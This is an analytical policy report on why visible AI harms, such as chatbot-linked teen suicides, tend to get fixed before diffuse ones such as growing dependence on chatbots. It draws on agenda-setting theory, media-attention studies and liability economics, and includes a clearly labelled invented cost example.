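# How the visibility of an AI harm shapes whether labs and regulators fix it

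## What makes an AI harm visible or diffuse

Some harms caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems are much easier for outsiders to notice than others. Some are events with a date and a victim, while others build up across millions of users without a distinct event. Several researchers have argued that this difference shapes which harms AI companies and governments address, and that slow, diffuse harms get less attention than they deserve.

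In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after discussing suicide with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company that August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). Over roughly the same period, the share of US adults who ever use a chatbot rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, though the question was slightly reworded. *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on that survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), finds that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily and one in ten use them for emotional support. Use isn't dependence, and most of these people are presumably fine. But if some are slowly becoming more dependent on a chatbot than is good for them, nobody can say exactly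 when this began or who the victims are.

The Raine case is a visible harm, one that outsiders can notice as an event with a date, identifiable victims and usually a named product. Where growing reliance does damage, the harm is diffuse. It spreads thinly over many people or a long time, so people detect it mainly in statistics. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for much the same thing, meaning ongoing, low-severity harms across large populations, with no clear onset, no point of resolution and no single incident to isolate. Unlike a hazard, which might hurt someone later, a standing condition is already doing harm.

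Both definitions concern what outsiders can see, but the company may see much more. According to Fortune (2025), the Raine family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were. Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, almost all the early signs are held by developers, who have the least reason to report them.

### Five properties that can come apart

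The visibility of an AI harm combines five separate features: suddenness, identifiable victims, attribution to one company, ease of recording and press coverage. Many harms have only some of these, but the five are easy to conflate because a chatbot-linked death tends to have them all.

A harm can be diffuse for months and then suddenly become visible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, describes a 14-year-old who killed himself after several months of attachment to a persona on the companion service Character.AI. The study points out that no single reply in such a relationship needs to cross a safety threshold. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms, separates harms that occur in one exchange from those that take many exchanges or much longer, and finds that safety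 frameworks mostly cover single exchanges.

An AI harm can also have obvious victims but no known culprit. This is clearest in deepfake scams, where a fraudster uses AI to imitate a real person's face or voice. In one case, two Canadians got a call from what sounded like their son, asking for money for legal fees. The developer of the voice tool is unknown. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reviewed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms compiled mostly from news stories. In 9.4% of them, neither the developer nor whoever deployed the system was known. Of those cases, 80% involved deepfakes, and 44 were attempted or successful scams.

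In other cases, the product is known but outsiders can't identify the people affected. OpenAI has disclosed, in figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania, yet no outsider could name one of them. Even when the product is known, someone still has to show that it caused the harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Causation is disputed in that case despite a full chat history, and it is far harder to establish for a person who has only become lonelier. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that the chatbot might be contributing to the isolation, or the person might be using it because they were already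 isolated, or both.

A harm has to leave evidence to be recorded. Anyone can copy and share a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves nothing similar to share. The same harm can also enter the records both as individual cases and as estimates of many cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each an individual suicide. For 2025 they found twelve, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the twelve were individual cases. The others were safety tests and composite reports, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and they account for nearly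 the whole estimate.

Press coverage is a poor guide to severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that policymakers build automated tools to flag over-represented incidents, such as those that go viral despite their low severity.

"Visible harms get fixed" could mean several things, some of which may be false. Richards and colleagues, for example, found no sign that a known culprit makes a response more likely. Incidents in which one company had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with a recorded response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. The sample is small, and most of the recorded responses came from victims, lawmakers and others who had no part in causing the harm. Still, the pattern suggests that a missing culprit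 can spur legislators to act, because they see victims with no one to hold responsible, even while the maker of the tool does nothing.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that AI companies and regulators fix visible harms and leave diffuse harms unaddressed. The weak claim is that they address diffuse harms later, or only once somebody has tied the harm to a visible case. After a user's suicide, for example, a company would only improve its handling of suicidal users under the strong claim, while under the weak claim it might limit emotional dependence for all its users, including the great majority who were never at risk of suicide.

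In this report, a "fix", or mitigation, is a change to a product, a policy or a law that is meant to reduce a harm. An announcement alone doesn't count, because companies nearly always announce something after a public scandal, and almost any scandal would then seem to have led to a fix.

The closest match to this claim in the literature is Li and colleagues' Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which holds that focusing on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents risks overlooking harms that accumulate through everyday use. Their position paper supports the thesis by reasoning about how attention and testing work, without counting which harms got fixed. It also contrasts slow harms with both past incidents and imagined catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. An imagined catastrophe has salience, meaning that people pay attention to it, but it has no date or victims, so it isn't a visible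 harm in the sense defined above.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Suppose that companies do fix visible harms more often. Visibility might still not be the reason.

The simplest alternative explanation is that visible harms get fixed first because they are worse. A death is about as bad as a harm to one person gets, while a slight decline in self-reliance may be close to trivial. If so, fixing the visible harm first is sensible triage. But small or rare effects add up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that they risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which is still a lot of conversations given how widely people use these systems. This shows that a diffuse harm could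 be as serious in total as a visible one, but researchers would still need to show that it is.

Visible harms may also be easier to fix. Li and colleagues observe that a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce, compare with others and assign to a team. An engineer who has the harmful reply can train the model against it and check whether it comes back. When a harm emerges over hundreds of unobjectionable replies, it isn't obvious what the engineer should change. Ease of fixing is hard to separate from visibility, because the same record lets journalists see the harm and engineers work on it.

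A company that cared only about lawsuits, and not about headlines, would fix much the same harms. The Raine family could sue because there was a death, a family and a defendant. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whose Risks Count?* that when a harm falls on everyone, no single person can hold the company to account.

Last, fixing visible harms may cost companies less revenue. Few customers will leave because a chatbot refuses to discuss methods of suicide. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for the distortions studied. The ratings come only from users who chose to leave feedback, but they suggest that removing a diffuse harm may mean removing something people like.

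These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies, so it is important to know which one matters most. If the main cause is inattention, better statistics and more reporting on diffuse harms should help. If it is legal risk, publicity will do little until somebody can sue companies or a regulator can fine them. If companies are putting the worst harms first, there may be nothing to remedy.

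### What evidence would separate them

One way to test whether visibility matters is to compare equally severe harms. If a company fixes the visible one and ignores the diffuse one, severity can't explain the difference. But it is hard to measure severity with a scale that doesn't bias the result. Gomez and colleagues tried scoring two cumulative harms on a five-level severity scale. One was the non-consensual sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, about 6,700 an hour at the peak, and the other was psychological harm from chatbot use. Both scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators had plainly treated them as severe. The scale didn't account well for distress, dependence or loss of dignity, and it had no way to combine scores across categories. A researcher who relied on it would rate diffuse harms as mild and wrongly conclude that severity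 explains why nobody fixed them.

The timing of fixes can also help test whether severity or publicity drives them. Fixes driven by severity should follow the harm, or at least the company's discovery of it, while fixes driven by publicity should cluster after the news. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) records that on 26 August 2025, four months after Raine's death and on the day his parents filed suit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. That looks like a response to publicity, but it looks equally like a response to legal risk, since the lawsuit and the headlines came at the same time. Telling the two apart requires cases where only one is present, such as a widely shared jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) that embarrasses a company but gives nobody grounds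 to sue. Release dates can also mislead, because a company may have started work on a fix long before the news broke.

The most direct evidence against the strong claim would be a diffuse harm that somebody fixed without a visible case to prompt them. A few good examples would refute the claim and show what else can prompt a fix. One candidate is an indicator, a regularly collected measurement such as the level of lead in children's blood, which can reveal a problem that no single incident would.

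Any of these tests also has to establish whether the harm went down. Raw incident counts won't show that because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, they depend on how readily people report incidents and how many people use the system, as well as how often using it causes harm. If use doubles and recorded harm rises by half, the system has probably become safer per use, even as the headlines get worse.

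### What labs, platforms and regulators can change

Who can fix a harm depends on where the failure lies. Jiao and colleagues assigned each of their 1,331 incidents to one main failure. Only 196 were failures of the model itself, such as unreliability or made-up facts, which are for developers to fix. Another 779 came from how organisations designed, deployed or governed a product, 297 from misuse, and 59 from the handling of private data. The coders agreed only moderately on these labels, so the proportions are rough, and the sample includes only incidents that reached the public record. Still, a lab that improved only its model would not address most of these incidents.

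AI labs control how they train a model, what it remembers between conversations, how warmly it talks and what they test before release. For diffuse harms, the tests matter most, and Li and colleagues want labs to evaluate long histories of use as well as single replies. Trust-and-safety teams, the staff who handle abuse and harm on online platforms, can remove content, suspend accounts, check ages and write the rules for what users may post. Much of this work starts from a particular post or account, so it suits visible harms better than diffuse ones. Platforms can also change their design. Richards and colleagues note that platforms help hide who made a deepfake by letting people share it under a pseudonym with no source attached.

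Existing AI reporting laws are designed around individual events. As of May 2026, only the European Union and California had AI-specific reporting duties in law, with New York's due in 2027, according to Mengesha and colleagues. California's law, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and sets thresholds as high as 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act has no working procedure for adding small incidents together. Gomez and colleagues point out that simply extending such rules to ongoing harms would fail, because a harm that never stops would set off a permanent alert that everyone would learn to ignore.

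One proposal is to borrow from finance, where banks expect some fraud, track losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator would do the same with, say, the share of users showing signs of psychological distress, and would act on an abnormal rise. Setting a threshold would first require agreed categories of harm and then continuous measurement. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things and publish occasional snapshots, and the companies hold most of the conversations needed to calculate a baseline.

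## How events, victims and blame put a problem on the agenda

Officials and executives can work on only a few problems at a time. Political scientists call those problems the agenda, and they have spent half a century studying what gets onto it. Most of their evidence comes from American government, and much of it concerns natural disasters, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy. It suggests that a harm tied to a specific date and victim is more likely to get attention, but that attention often doesn't lead to a fix.

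### From condition to problem

People put up with many bad things without expecting anyone to fix them. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon called these things "conditions". A condition becomes a problem once people believe somebody should do something about it. After interviewing people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy, Kingdon concluded that a problem gets serious consideration when three largely separate "streams" come together.

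The problem stream consists of the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of solutions that specialists have been developing, often for years before others took an interest. The politics stream covers the public mood, interest groups and who is in power. When a pressing problem, a workable solution and a receptive government coincide, a "window" opens briefly, and someone with a proposal ready can push it through. If a chatbot-linked death is in the news but nobody has drafted a rule that would have helped, or the governing party opposes regulation, the law stays as it was.

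Officials learn about problems from events, feedback on existing programmes, and indicators such as case counts. Kingdon doubted that indicators and feedback were usually enough. He thought most problems need "a little push" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*), such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

Diffuse harms may be harder to fix, and Kingdon's model also shows why that matters politically. Specialists drop ideas that look technically unworkable, too expensive or contrary to prevailing values. If they drop every proposal for preventing dependence on chatbots, no solution will be ready, however alarmed the public is.

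Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), asked why many policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Congress has limited attention, they argue, so it leaves each subject to a small circle of agencies, committees and companies, who mostly agree with each other and present their work in a flattering light. When outsiders take notice, they are usually critical. Their criticism attracts new participants, who take the matter to courts, states or rival committees, and the old circle can lose control quickly.

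According to Baumgartner and Jones, the protective circle around US nuclear power, for example, had broken up by the mid-1970s, several years before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Anyone who looked only at what followed the accident would credit it with a change that was already well under way.

Public attention also fades. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in his essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, only experts and interest groups care about a problem, even though it may be at its worst. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery" and confidence that society can solve the problem if it tries. People gradually realise how much a solution would require, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. They get bored or discouraged, and another issue replaces it. Press pressure on social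 media platforms later followed the same pattern. But the agencies and programmes that governments set up at the peak usually survive, so a brief burst of attention can have lasting effects.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was dull to watch. Dependence on chatbots seems to meet all three conditions. He expected interest in pollution to fade more slowly than most, partly because people could see dirty air and blame it on a small group of rich villains.

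### Why some disasters change the law and others don't

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, gave it a definition that researchers could test. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw. Many AI harms would not meet the timing condition, because developers hold most of the early evidence.

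Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. Three Mile Island led to less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to the accident's intangible effects and to an already polarised debate about nuclear power.

The contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes is more surprising, because both wreck buildings and kill people on camera, yet earthquakes have usually changed policy more. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture given a few months before Hurricane Katrina, lists many laws that followed earthquakes. The 1933 Long Beach earthquake damaged schools, and California then required stronger school buildings. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, the state passed laws on hospital safety and on building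 near faults. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create an equivalent for wind damage until 2004. Birkland could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had changed state policy as much as the earthquakes had.

He offers several reasons:

- Earthquakes had a large community of engineers and seismologists who kept pressing for a national programme, while the equivalent community for hurricanes was small.
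- Nobody can predict an earthquake, which makes people dread it more and gives them more reason to prepare buildings in advance. Hurricane warnings let people rely on evacuation.
- Many large earthquakes hit one state, California, which became good at putting lessons into practice. Hurricane damage was scattered.
- Engineers can do much of the work of protecting against earthquakes. Protection against hurricanes relies more on restricting where people may build, which is generally unpopular.

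Birkland's study of congressional testimony supports the point about experts. When no particular disaster was under discussion, witnesses on earthquakes talked mainly about the national programme for reducing the hazard, while those on hurricanes still talked mainly about disaster relief. He describes natural disaster policy as "policy without publics", meaning it depends on technical experts to advance it.

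Nearly all the disasters Birkland compared were highly visible, so visibility can't explain why their results differed so much. Visibility also attracts opponents. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which get a lot of attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research finding that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that change tends to come after similar events accumulate. If that holds for AI, the first death linked to a new kind of product may matter mostly because it makes later deaths harder to dismiss.

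### Blame, and who organises to assign it

Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that conditions become political problems when people come to see them as the result of human action. She distinguished four kinds of causal story. In a story of accident, nobody chose the action or the result, as with bad weather. In a story of intent, somebody meant to do the harm. In a story of inadvertence, somebody acted on purpose but didn't foresee the result or was careless about it. In a mechanical story, somebody designed a system or gave orders, and machines or obedient people carried out the plan.

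Much of the politics is a dispute over how to explain a harm. Victims and reformers try to show carelessness or intent, while those they accuse prefer to call it an accident, or at least to blame somebody else's carelessness. Birkland's lecture gives the examples of the fast-food chain Jack in the Box, which blamed its suppliers after children fell ill from its hamburgers in 1993, and the airline ValuJet, which blamed a contractor after a fatal crash in 1996. Suddenness can help the accused. DeLeo and colleagues, drawing on Stone, observe that officials can shift the blame to chance by claiming an event was unforeseeable.

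Stone also saw that complicated explanations do badly in politics, because they don't identify anyone who could take responsibility or any obvious place to intervene. This is a serious disadvantage for diffuse harms. For example, a user's loneliness may be both a cause and a result of heavy chatbot use, which makes it hard to build a campaign or a hearing around that harm.

Somebody also has to campaign. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why people who each lose a little rarely organise. Suppose a practice costs a million people $20 each and earns one company $20 million. The company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Each of the million people would gain at most $20 from a successful campaign, would get it whether or not they helped, and would barely affect the outcome by joining. So most of them leave the campaigning to others, even if they all want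 the practice to stop. Olson thought large groups would overcome this only if they could compel people to contribute or offer members something that others couldn't get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are much better at organising.

Bereaved parents are a small group with a great deal at stake, and they know who they are, whereas most of the very large number of people who have become slightly worse at reasoning for themselves don't know it. Olson's theory does have trouble explaining why large environmental and consumer groups exist, which is partly because foundations and wealthy donors pay for many of them. Experts can also press for protection on behalf of people who haven't organised, as engineers and seismologists did in earthquake policy.

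### Attention follows the form of a harm as well as its severity

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and US network television covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of almost the same size. The US ambassador declared that earlier storm a disaster two days after it struck, and its victims received American relief, which the victims of the 1999 storm did not.

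Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this pair of storms was typical. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no influence. They therefore looked for things that reduce coverage of a disaster but are unrelated to its severity. They used whether the Olympic Games were on and how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three items, which measures how much else was happening. If relief falls when these other stories fill the news, and the disasters are no milder, then the loss of coverage is the likely cause.

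Eisensee and Strömberg applied this to 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. A disaster during the Olympics was about five percentage points less likely to make the news and about six points less likely to receive relief. This is a substantial drop, since only about a fifth of all the disasters received any. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. The result doesn't seem to be simply due to the Olympics distracting officials, since it held when they removed the most politically charged Games. It also held when they dropped the busiest third of news periods each year, although the estimates were less precise with fewer cases.

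Some disasters were so severe that they would have received relief without news coverage, and many had no chance of relief even with it. Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raised the probability of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average across all disasters. For borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening, they put the effect at around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. The decision they studied was also fairly cheap. For most of the period, a declaration let the head of the US mission spend up to $25,000, though more could follow. Coverage might have less effect on a company deciding whether to redesign a profitable product.

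Television coverage also depended heavily on the kind of disaster. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After adjusting for the numbers killed and affected, the country and the date, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how many deaths each kind of disaster needed to match the coverage of one volcano death. A flood needed 674, a drought 2,395 and a food shortage 38,920.

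The well-known famine figure is imprecise because the data contain only 38 food shortages, of which the networks covered about 3%, or roughly one. A shift of one standard error in the estimate would change the ratio about fivefold. The paper's introduction also attributes the ratio, rounded to 40,000, to drought, which its own table contradicts. The ordering is more believable than the number, and newer data support it. University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,600 disasters since 2016, in which foreign media favoured sudden disasters with dramatic images. In an earlier version of that study, Fetzer and Garg (2025) also found that coverage was strongly related to the number of deaths. Severity therefore matters, but a slow disaster has to be much worse than a sudden one to get the same coverage.

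Officials' decisions on relief depended more on the number of people affected than television coverage did. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, a tenfold rise in the number killed raised the chance of both coverage and relief by about ten percentage points. A tenfold rise in the number affected raised the chance of relief by about as much, but the chance of coverage by only three. That difference is mildly encouraging for harms such as dependence, which mostly don't kill people, provided that somebody counts those affected.

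#### Is it the named victim?

A popular explanation for this is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) used field experiments to test whether people would correct for this effect once they were taught about it. Those who were taught about it gave less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell.

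Later studies have found little support for the effect. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found a very small average correlation of 0.05. The effect appeared reliably mainly under particular conditions, such as a request for money for a single victim or a photograph of a child in poverty. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) tried to replicate the 2007 experiments and found no effect. It also reanalysed the studies pooled in the 2016 paper, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and estimated an average effect close to zero after correcting for this.

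The related claim that people tend to offer less help as the group of victims grows has somewhat better support, from *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people. But it would be unwise to base an account of AI policy on the idea that a named victim moves people in a way that a statistic can't.

Named victims could still matter for more practical reasons. A reporter needs somebody to interview, a court needs a plaintiff, and a legislative committee needs a witness. In practice, much of the advantage of having a named victim may be that the story gets told at all. The donation experiments provide little evidence on this, because the experimenters supply the victim's story themselves.

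#### When alarm feeds on itself

Attention can also grow well beyond the event that started it, as *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, explains. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each person who mentions a danger makes it easier for others to recall. Those who know little about the subject take the general concern as evidence, and those with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Activists and companies who understand this process can set it off deliberately. One of the paper's examples is Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. After a 1989 television report linked it to cancer in children, apple sales dropped and the manufacturer withdrew it from use on food. Kuran and Sunstein considered the alarm far out of proportion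 to the risk.

They accept that some cascades do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. But they worry mainly that regulators will spend too much on vivid dangers, and they wanted to shield agencies from short-lived public panics. Other risk researchers have replied that public fear often reflects things that death counts leave out, such as whether people chose the risk and who profits from it. For AI, the theory implies that a heavily publicised harm might get more of a fix than it deserves, and that a diffuse harm could become salient without a real focusing event if enough people repeat a memorable anecdote about it.

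### How slow problems get attention

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test because it dominated politics without being a focusing event in Birkland's sense. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, point out that it was not sudden, it was global, and US health officials knew about it before most of the public did. To see what drove attention, they counted quarterly mentions of COVID-19 and several earlier diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and compared these counts with the number of cases worldwide. Mentions in both publications rose strongly with COVID-19 cases.

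The results for two earlier diseases are more relevant to diffuse harms. H5N1 bird flu never infected more than 120 people in a year, yet mentions in Congress rose with its case count, while coverage in the *Times* showed no clear relationship to it. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, coverage in the *Times* rose with the case count, but mentions in Congress showed no clear relationship. These are correlations from one country and one newspaper, so they are weak evidence. Still, they suggest that legislators sometimes respond to a slowly rising case count without much prompting from the press. Earlier work by DeLeo found that fear of a bird flu pandemic led US policymakers to revisit how they organised for health emergencies and who was liable for vaccines, before one had happened.

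DeLeo and colleagues conclude that events and indicators lie on a continuum. They sort problems by how fast the numbers rise and how long the episode lasts.

| Rise in cases | Duration | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Short | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention from US policymakers |
| Gradual | Long | H5N1 bird flu | Preparation in advance |
| Rapid | Short | SARS in 2003 | A burst of attention that soon fades |
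| Rapid | Long | COVID-19 | Several windows, used mostly for relief |

Growing dependence on chatbots would presumably belong with bird flu, as a gradual rise over a long period. Governments prepare in advance for problems in this row, but dependence differs from bird flu in two ways. The World Health Organization was publishing bird flu case counts, while nobody regularly publishes an equivalent count for dependence. Bird flu also alarmed people because a few cases might have been the start of a catastrophe. A harm that just continues at a low level may not frighten anyone in the same way, however accurate the statistics are.

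Even overwhelming attention to COVID-19 didn't produce much prevention. Congress passed eleven laws on it between March and the third quarter of 2020, nearly all dealing with relief, testing or making existing programmes more flexible. None was designed to stop the next pandemic, although DeLeo and colleagues ended their analysis during the crisis. They also noticed that the public seemed to respond more to milestones, such as 100,000 deaths, than to the daily count. Anyone publishing statistics on a diffuse harm could use this, because passing a round number gives reporters a dated event to report.

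### What drew US policymakers to AI

Scandals seem to have had little influence on the US government's early plans for AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 AI policy documents that the federal government had collected as reflecting its priorities between 2016 and 2020. His definition of a focusing event was looser than Birkland's and included technical advances and moves by rival countries as well as disasters. Nearly 96% of the events in the documents, and 84% of the indicators, concerned subjects such as technical progress, the economy and geopolitics. Only ten of the documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest.

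By then the press had reported on wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, sexist hiring algorithms and fatal crashes of self-driving cars, but the documents hardly mentioned these visible harms. Yet 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics in some way, so officials could discuss the ethics of AI without mentioning anyone it had hurt. Schiff did all the coding himself, and most of the documents came from executive agencies, which may avoid citing scandals even when scandals have influenced them. His findings also predate ChatGPT and the deaths that people later linked to chatbots. Still, they show that a government can overlook a visible harm when it sees a technology mainly as a source of growth and national power.

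*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019, to see whose attention moved first. When the public tweeted more about AI, Congress tended to follow. This held for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for ethical concerns. Schiff warns that the method provides only suggestive evidence of causation. Ethics came up in 28% of the AI tweets by members of Congress, compared with 5% of the public's, so members may have been getting their ethical concerns from somewhere other than the public.

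Stories about victims can get a legislator's attention, at least briefly. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes a field experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition with China. According to the researchers' summary, carried by the digest The Living Library, stories raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the think tank, about as much as expert facts did. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that stories of ethical harm worked as well as stories about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

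Engagement here meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, which is very different from voting for a bill. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages could even reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. The similar response from both parties may also not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisan divisions entered a field that had at first looked bipartisan. If those divisions harden, polarised politics may limit the effect of the next AI disaster, as it did with Three Mile Island.

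## How a harm becomes a cost to the company that caused it

A company can change its product without waiting for a new law, and one reason to do so is that a harm has become expensive. A simple model of that expense is:

expected cost = probability that outsiders notice the harm × probability that they attribute it to the company × penalty

Attribution means tracing a harm to a particular product or company well enough to blame it or hold it liable. The penalty includes damages, fines, and the loss of users and staff.

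### A worked example

Suppose a company's chatbot causes two harms. Its replies contribute to ten deaths, a visible harm, and it leaves 20 million users slightly worse at doing things for themselves, a diffuse harm. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Visible harm | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10 | 20 million |
| Damage per person | $10 million | $50 |
| Total damage | $100 million | $1 billion |
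| Probability that outsiders notice | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of attribution, once noticed | 80% | 5% |
| Penalty if attributed | $100 million | $300 million |
| Expected cost to the company | $72 million | $3 million |

The diffuse harm does ten times as much damage as the visible one but costs the company a twenty-fourth as much. If each would cost $20 million to fix, a company that cared only about money would fix only the visible harm, even though fixing the diffuse one would save its users $1 billion.

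Better statistics on the diffuse harm would not change this decision. Even if everybody noticed the harm, the expected cost would rise only to $15 million, still less than the cost of the fix. Raising the probability of attribution from 5% to 50% would bring the expected cost to $30 million, enough to justify the fix. Other numbers would give other answers, but because the terms multiply, one very small term can keep the expected cost low even when the others rise a lot.

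Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modelled how much a firm spends on safety when it might not be sued or might be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. A firm spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off if the firm minimises *x + p(x)h*. But victims sue only with probability *q*, and the firm can't pay more than its assets, *y*. A firm that worries only about lawsuits therefore minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*. If victims sue one time in ten, a firm that could pay the full damages takes only as much care over a $50 million harm as it should take over a $5 million one. Shavell's examples of harms that may escape a lawsuit are those that are hard to trace to their source or highly dispersed.

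Courts could raise damages to make up for the harms a company isn't held liable for. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond compensation only when the injurer had a significant chance of avoiding liability. A company held liable for one harm in ten would then pay ten times the damage each time it was held liable. This works badly for very diffuse harms. In the example above, the company has a 1% chance of paying for the diffuse harm, so the award would have to be $100 billion, which is more than most companies own.

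Regulation doesn't depend on a victim suing. In Shavell's model, it does better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely enough, and a combination of the two is often best. But the regulator doesn't know how much risk each firm creates, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. The regulator also has to know the average harm, and nobody outside the companies can make a good estimate of the harm from dependence on chatbots.

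### Why attribution fails in court

Someone who sues over an injury generally has to prove that the defendant's product more likely than not caused it. Diffuse harms seldom leave evidence like the chat history in the Raine case, so the plaintiff has to rely on statistics.

Courts have met this problem in toxic-exposure cases. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of a lung cancer that might have come from smoking, medical X-rays or some other exposure. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 would get a disease anyway, and pollution from a factory raises the number to 15. The factory caused a third of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones. Each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the factory was responsible, so all 15 lose, and the factory pays nothing for the five cases it caused. If the pollution had raised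 the number to 25, each patient could show a 60% chance. All 25 might then win, and the factory would pay for ten cases it didn't cause.

A plaintiff who relies on statistics alone must therefore show that the product more than doubled the risk. This is especially hard for common conditions. If 30% of people are lonely anyway and a chatbot raises the figure to 40% among its users, it has made 100,000 more people lonely per million users. Yet each lonely user can show only a one-in-four chance that the chatbot was the cause.

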